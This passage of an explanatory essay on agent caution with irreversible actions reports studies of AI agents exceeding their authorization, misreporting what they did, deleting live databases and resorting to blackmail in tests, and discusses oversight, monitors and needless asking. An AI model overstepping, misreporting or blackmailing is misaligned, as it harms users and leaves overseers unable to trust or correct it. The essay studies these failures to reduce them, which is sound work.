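This suggests a compromise in which the agent is always as careful with irreversible actions as it would be if no safeguards existed, whatever it believes about who is watching. For everything else, such as reading files, drafting text, answering questions or editing code under version control, it relies on the assurance. A false statement about reviewers or simulations then can't make it careless about deleting something. Testers can learn from its behavior in tests, as long as it also follows the rule during them. The rule also gives a badly motivated model no new reason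 to work out whether it is unchecked.

The rule's cost falls on people whose safeguards work. In the example, even an agent without safeguards goes ahead when less than $5,000 is at stake, so the rule doesn't require a pause before every irreversible action. Above about $72,500, an agent with 95 percent credence in the assurance would pause even without the rule. Between those figures, the rule makes it pause even though it calculates that pausing costs more than it can expect to save. With $20,000 at stake, the agent spends $100 to remove an expected loss of $27.60, wasting more than $70 each time.

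That money protects against the assurance being wrong. For a $20,000 loss, the rule pays for itself if both safeguards are missing for more than about 23 percent of such actions. Anthropic found no apparent safeguard for about 20 percent of all tool calls, but the share for irreversible actions is unknown, so for losses of this size the rule could either waste a little money or be well worth its cost. If the precaution is asking a person, it also causes approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, so the rule is tolerable only because irreversible actions are rare.

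This approach also requires the agent to judge which actions are irreversible, though it no longer has to know whether anyone is watching. The agents that emptied the wrong database and followed a link out of a test copy misjudged this. OpenAI's rule about real side effects helps, because an agent that treats every database as live can't justify a deletion by assuming the database is only a test copy. But the rule doesn't help if the agent mistakes a deletion for a comparison.

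Some mistakes are also reversible only for a limited time. An error in a file with 30 days of saved versions can be undone only if somebody notices it within 30 days. In a deployment where nobody ever looks at the results, such mistakes become permanent. An agent that relies on the assurance for all its reversible work will take too little care there. To do better, it would have to pay some attention to whether it is unattended.

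Operators can make the rule less burdensome by exempting particular actions from it. An instruction such as "Erase these 40,000 records tonight; I restored the backup on Friday" is much better evidence than a general statement that backups exist. It names the action and the safeguard, and the sender claims to have tested that safeguard. The claim can still be false, and the agent should check that the instruction came from the operator.

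## What greater caution consists of, and whether agents show it

An agent that takes full care with irreversible actions, no matter who is watching, still has to know which precautions to take. The obvious one is to ask a person. An agent working alone may get no reply, but most of the useful precautions don't need one.

### Precautions, from cheap to expensive

Suppose an architecture firm tells an agent to free up space on a shared drive overnight by clearing out finished projects. The easiest precaution is to replace deletion with a reversible action, such as compressing the old folders or moving them to cheaper storage. Among reversible approaches, OpenAI prefers those the assistant can undo itself to those the user would have to undo. However, a reversible substitute may not fully accomplish the task. Compressing folders frees less space than deleting them, and a firm that has to erase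 personal data can't just archive it.

If deletion is the only option, the agent can copy the folders first. The copy helps only if it is stored where the deletion can't reach it, and PocketOS's volume backups were not. The agent should also restore a few files from the copy before deleting anything, to check that it works.

A dry run lists what an action would change without changing anything. It is most useful if the agent first writes down what it expects to see. If the firm has finished about 200 projects and the dry run lists 900 folders, something is wrong with the search, and the agent can find this out without asking anybody. The dry run itself has to be harmless, though. The agent that emptied a live database in July 2026 believed it was only making a comparison.

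The agent can also narrow the job. It might delete ten folders and check that nothing has broken before continuing, or delete only the folders that the request clearly covers. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code applies a strict version of this idea by treating whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it, so a vague request to tidy up doesn't authorize a mass deletion. Narrowing the job hinders the work more than a dry run does, because it slows the work or leaves some of it undone.

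A record of the agent's actions helps people notice damage and repair it while they still can, though it doesn't prevent the damage. OpenAI asks for documentation of each action, with instructions for reversing it. The agent should write this as it works, from the results of its tool calls rather than from memory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classified failures that users had reported online, and in about a tenth of them the agent had misreported what it did.

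Asking takes a person's time and attention. A good question specifies the exact action, what can't be undone, and what the agent has already checked. If the agent only asks "Can I clean up the drive?", a yes doesn't establish which actions the person approved. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and the check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent to an action that the statement didn't cover.

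Stopping usually has the greatest downside of any precaution, because the work doesn't get done, and a badly timed stop can also do damage. If an agent is moving a database to a new server and stops after deleting the old copy but before connecting the new one, the company has no working database. OpenAI wants agents to prepare for a plan that fails or a system that shuts down partway through. Here, that means copying the database, checking the copy, switching to it, and only then deleting the original, so that the company always has a working database. The agent should also leave a note of what it has finished and how to continue or reverse it.

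The cheap precautions can make the expensive ones unnecessary. In the earlier example, an action with a possible $100,000 loss and no safeguards had an expected loss of $2,000, so a $100 question was well worth asking. If the agent first makes a backup that would recover 80 percent of the loss, the expected loss falls to $400. If a dry run then reveals three quarters of the mistakes before they happen, it falls to

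$2,000 × 0.20 × 0.25 = $100

and the question is worth no more than it costs. The agent has built itself a safeguard that wasn't there before. But the calculation assumes that the backup and the dry run don't fail together. An agent that has confused two folders may back up one, delete the other, and read the dry run as confirming its plan.

### An agreed scope and a time limit

Many of these decisions are easier if the user and the agent settle them in advance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires a "scope of autonomy", a shared understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. Sometimes the product sets the scope, as when a user turns on automatic edits in a coding tool.

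In other cases, the agent proposes the scope. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights, three hotel nights near Canary Wharf and the local transport, proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks the user to confirm all of this. The user then answers one question instead of several later on. If the agent can't finish the job within the scope, it has to tell the user and ask for a wider one.

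OpenAI suggests storing the scope as a structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that the platform can enforce it. In long runs, a spending limit enforced by software still applies after compaction has removed it from the agent's context window. Sub-agents must work under the same scope and obey the same requests to stop. Some activities need explicit authorization every time, including hacking, deception and starting sub-agents.

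OpenAI's list of side effects includes web requests that carry private data, as well as deletions and payments. In one example, a user gives a Social Security number while asking about a tax credit, and a web page tells the assistant to put the number in a web address and visit it. An agent could easily treat this as reading a page, but the visit would disclose the number to a stranger.

The shutdown timer is the part of the scope that matters most to an unattended agent, because it ends the work if nobody is there to renew the scope. A timer limits how long a mistake can go on, but it does little against a sudden one, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. A timer can also expire in the middle of a step, so an agent should check how much time is left before it starts anything it can't safely leave half done.

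These provisions describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the document.

### When nobody answers

Suppose the agent at the architecture firm finds 30 folders that may belong to unfinished projects, asks about them, and hears nothing. Treating the silence as permission would make asking pointless, but abandoning the whole job would lose a night's work because someone missed one notification.

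When uncertainty persists, OpenAI advises making reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible situations and avoiding significant risks that nobody has approved. Here, the agent can compress the clearly finished projects, because the firm would want this whatever it decides about the other 30, and someone can undo it. It leaves the doubtful folders alone and puts its question where people will see it on Monday morning, not only in a chat channel that nobody reads on Sunday.

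An operator can decide in advance that silence counts as approval, for example by telling the agent to announce each deletion and carry it out a week later unless somebody objects. That can work well if the announcements reach someone. The agent can't adopt this rule on its own, because it would then be approving its own requests.

Sometimes waiting is the choice that can't be undone. If the drive will be full by four in the morning and the firm's email will then stop working, the agent should look for the smallest permitted step that prevents this, such as moving a few finished projects to other storage. If every available step carries a serious risk that nobody approved, it should stop and report. OpenAI makes inaction the default when two of its highest-level rules conflict, but it sets no such default for ordinary uncertainty, where doing nothing can also cause harm.

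As a last resort, Anthropic's Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in when its automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in one session. If the agent is running without an interface, the software can't ask anyone, so it ends the process. This keeps an agent from trying variations of an action until one gets through. But the agent can't clean up once its process has ended, which is another reason to keep the work in a safe state throughout.

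### The difference between caution and taking charge

Caution means limiting the agent's own actions, whereas taking charge means doing something nobody assigned, such as reporting a customer to the police, locking a colleague out of an account or overriding the operator's decision.

OpenAI forbids its models to enforce laws or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest how to raise the matter but must not message the colleague on its own. The models should also never directly pursue OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity unless someone explicitly tells them to. They can still object to an instruction. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Claude's constitution similarly favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

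This restraint is hardest to defend when the agent really is alone. If the operator is committing fraud, raising concerns with the operator may achieve nothing and leave the victims unprotected. A human employee in that position might feel obliged to report the fraud.

But an agent usually sees only some of the documents, can't interview anyone, and can't easily take back a false accusation. Suppose one company in a thousand is committing fraud, and agents recognize 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly suspect 1 percent of honest companies. Among a million companies, they would report 900 guilty ones and 9,990 honest ones, so about 92 percent of the reports would be false. Someone could also plant documents to provoke a report. The rule also leaves the 900 guilty companies unreported, which becomes harder to justify if agents make fewer false accusations.

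An agent can also take too much control by stopping things. Suppose an agent sends a clinic's appointment reminders and finds a suspicious link in one of them. It would be cautious to hold back that message and tell the staff, but shutting down all the reminders would be a decision about how to run the clinic, and patients may miss appointments.

### How often agents exceed their authority

The best evidence on whether agents stay within their instructions comes from AuthorizationBench, the benchmark behind the 19.2 percent figure mentioned in connection with long action chains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. For each, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions the user had not authorized. They then varied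 the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to produce 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare.

In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum, but the user hasn't authorized it to post there. Every task can be finished without unauthorized actions, but nothing blocks them, so whether the agent takes one depends on its own restraint.

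Zhang and colleagues tested four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They ran each model in three different harnesses, with its reasoning effort set either low or high. Each of the 24 configurations ran all 286 tasks once, for 6,864 runs. Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its judgments about authorization.

The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5 percent for the best configuration to 26.6 percent for the worst. Agents that finished the job overstepped no less often, with an unauthorized action in 19.1 percent of completed runs. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the tasks came from situations where agents had already gone wrong. But the judge looked only for the actions listed for each task, so it would have missed any other overstepping.

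More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 percent. Extra reasoning may help an agent notice a limit, but it may also help the agent find reasons to exceed it.

Agents also took little or no extra care when the stakes were higher. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the unauthorized action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy in one version but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs with the harm and 20.8 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent whose caution depended on expected harm should show a much larger gap. However, the pairs differed in the size of the harm, not in whether a safeguard existed, so this is only indirect evidence about how agents respond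 to a missing safeguard.

Overstepping depended heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3 percent of the 720 combinations of task and configuration. If every run had carried an independent 19.2 percent risk, the figure would have been about 47 percent. Agents tend to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks, so an operator who identifies those tasks can set limits on them.

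### Whether asking keeps agents within their authority

In 31.8 percent of the runs, the agent consulted the user before it finished. It overstepped in 14.0 percent of those runs and in 21.6 percent of the others. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and task area, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were 40 percent lower when the agent had consulted the user.

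This is a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask. They may ask more often in situations where the limit is easier to see. The analysis adjusted for the area of a task, such as finance or travel, but not for the individual task, and some tasks are much more tempting than others. An agent might also be more careful in some runs, and so both ask more and overstep less, even if the answers made no difference.

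The order of events also complicates the comparison. In 313 runs, the agent both asked the user a question and overstepped. In 214 of them (68.4 percent), every question came after the first unauthorized action, too late to prevent it. Agents overstepped in about 5 percent of the runs in which they asked a question before any overstepping (99 of 2,034), and in about 25 percent of the rest. This wider gap exaggerates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps in its first action has had no opportunity to ask beforehand. An experiment that required a question in half the runs, chosen at random, would measure the benefit more clearly.

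The user in these tests was also unusually helpful, because it was a model with a script that listed the unauthorized actions and instructed it to refuse each one. It always replied, and neither fatigue nor persuasion affected its answers. By contrast, Yan's human participants blocked about 60 percent of overreach when they reviewed each action separately.

In an unattended run, the agent's question may get no reply. The result then depends on what the agent does next, which AuthorizationBench didn't test. Its runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so they can't show whether an agent would wait overnight for a reply. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real users before anyone attributes the lower rate to asking.

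### What users complain about

User complaints are weaker evidence, but they also suggest that agents ask too little more often than too much. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents published in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a model, they identified 6,623 reports of agents carrying out work in ways their users hadn't expected. The agent had acted without asking for confirmation when it should have asked in 4.2 percent of these reports, and had asked needlessly in 1.2 percent.

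The difference depends partly on what counts as too much caution. Another 4.5 percent of reports were about agents that stopped before the job was done. Some may have been cautious, while others may simply have failed to finish. By contrast, 7.5 percent were about agents that did work outside the task.

These percentages don't measure how often each failure happens. People choose what to post, and a deleted folder makes a more interesting story than an unnecessary question. Many of the posts came from programmer communities. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident, and users can't report failures they never noticed.

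Mittal and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking 73 experienced users which of the failures described to them they had encountered. The answers were almost uncorrelated with how often each failure appeared on Reddit. Participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. The failures that do the most damage when no safeguard exists may therefore be underrepresented in complaints.

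The low number of complaints about needless questions is still surprising, since such questions are easy to notice. One reason may be that people don't mind them much. Participants rated the seriousness of needless asking at about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control. People may also complain to the operator without writing a public post.

### The cost of asking too much

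Because of approval fatigue, each needless question makes the next one less valuable. With an expected loss of $2,000, a question is worth $340 on average if the person stops 17 percent of mistakes, as testers in Anthropic's coding study did early in a session. After fifty or more prompts, the testers stopped only 5 percent. At that rate the question is worth $100, the same as its cost, so asking has no net benefit even when the possible loss is $100,000 and there is no other safeguard.

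People also turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. About 62 percent had at some point bypassed permissions or turned off prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off. Some of these users probably worked in sandboxes where mistakes could do little harm, but others gave up a safeguard to avoid the interruptions.

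An agent should therefore save its questions for decisions that matter and combine them where it can. OpenAI tells its models to assume that a user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, which removes many trivial questions. Users also seem to pay more attention when asked about a whole plan than about one command, judging by how much more often Claude Code users reject plans.

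### Training on reasons as well as examples

Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of making assumptions. But the company points out that no standard test compares how reliably different agents reveal their uncertainty.

Kutasov and colleagues provide more detailed evidence in their work on blackmail and similar temptations. Examples of good behavior helped much more when they also gave ethical reasons. The conversations in which the model advised a user about a dilemma worked well only if the advice was good. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time instead of about 1 percent.

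Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations without tools. They suspect that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They then trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaved well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training.

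Training on reasons seems well suited to teaching caution, because no set of examples could cover every database, drive and mailing list that an agent might damage. A model that has learned why a tested backup matters could apply that reason to a system it has never seen. But nobody has shown that this training makes agents check their backups. The tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Each included a plainly wrong option, whereas an agent about to delete the wrong folder usually treats the deletion as part of its task.

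Anthropic found that its newer models show less biased reasoning of the kind Mythos 5 showed in its security exercise, and it tentatively credits updated training. It also says its pre-release audits gave no warning of a problem that severe, so a developer may not know before release whether such training has worked. OpenAI trains models to remember their instructions, but this addresses a different weakness, in which an agent forgets a rule it would otherwise have followed.

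### Telling the agent the truth about its safeguards

Even a well-trained agent needs facts about its situation, and often only the operator has them. An operator who writes "Our systems are protected" gives the agent almost no information. A more useful message would be "Nightly copies go to a separate account, and I restored one on November 3. Nobody reads outgoing email before it leaves," because the agent can infer that a deletion can probably be undone and an email can't. This message addresses specific harms, gives the date of the last test and states what is missing.

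Such statements go out of date, and honest but outdated text may mislead agents more often than attackers do. In 87 matched pairs of AuthorizationBench tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6 percent of runs with malicious instructions. The ordinary pressures included expired instructions and outdated documentation, but also others such as vague requests, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of outdated text. An operator can reduce the problem by having software write the statement from the current settings each time the agent starts.

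The operator may prefer to describe the backups but not the monitors, because a badly motivated model could exploit a list of monitors. Leaving the monitors out doesn't mislead an honest agent the way a false statement would. Testers sometimes have to deceive a model to find out how it behaves, but a model that often encounters false statements about its surroundings may learn to doubt true ones.

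### Permissions that hold whatever the model decides

Limiting an agent's permissions can prevent a mistake even when training has failed and the agent has misunderstood what it was told. If the agent at the architecture firm has a password that lets it move files but not delete them, it can't delete the wrong project, however sure it is. A bank can refuse transfers above a limit, and a storage company can delay every deletion by 48 hours, as Railway now does.

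Claude Code applies most fixed permission rules before its automated check evaluates an action. Administrators can also prohibit types of action, even if a user asks for them. The strength of such a prohibition depends on how the software enforces it. Anthropic's automated check is never supposed to approve sending private code or passwords outside the company, but the check is a model and has to detect the transfer first. If the agent's login lacks permission to delete files, however, the agent can't delete them even if no check detects the attempt.

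Strict limits take work to set up, and they block some legitimate actions. When limits become a nuisance, people can respond by writing broad exceptions to them, as Claude Code users did. Anthropic's software ignores the broadest of those exceptions while the automated check is on. An operator will probably get more protection from a few firm limits on irreversible actions than from many limits that people soon remove.

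### Who is responsible for a false assurance

Suppose an operator tells an agent that the firm makes nightly backups, and the agent deletes a folder partly for that reason, but the backups had stopped in March. The operator is mainly responsible, because they made the statement and could have checked it in a few minutes. An honest mistake may make the operator less blameworthy, but the firm is still accountable for the loss. Zhang and colleagues note that in professional work, the person who used the agent may also be held responsible for what it did.

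The provider is responsible for its own claims about filters and monitoring, and for how it has trained the model to respond to evidence that contradicts what it has been told. If the agent could see that the newest backup was eight months old and deleted the folder anyway, the false statement explains only part of the failure. Anthropic eventually took this view of its own security exercises. A supplier such as Railway can share responsibility if its product deletes data in a way customers had no good reason to expect.

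We can criticize the agent's decision, but the agent can't pay for the damage, so holding it responsible would leave the victim uncompensated. The victim may also be an outsider, like the software maintainer in the British test, who never relied on any assurance or agreed to the risk. The operator and the provider should compensate such a person first, then divide the cost between themselves.

Anthropic rightly tells its customers that security depends on choices by every party, and asks them to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. But shared responsibility also makes it easy for each party to assume that another has done the checking. The teams of Claude agents did better when one agent was responsible for the whole result. An operator could do something similar by making a named person responsible for each safeguard it describes to the agent, and having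 that person test the safeguard before the agent starts work.
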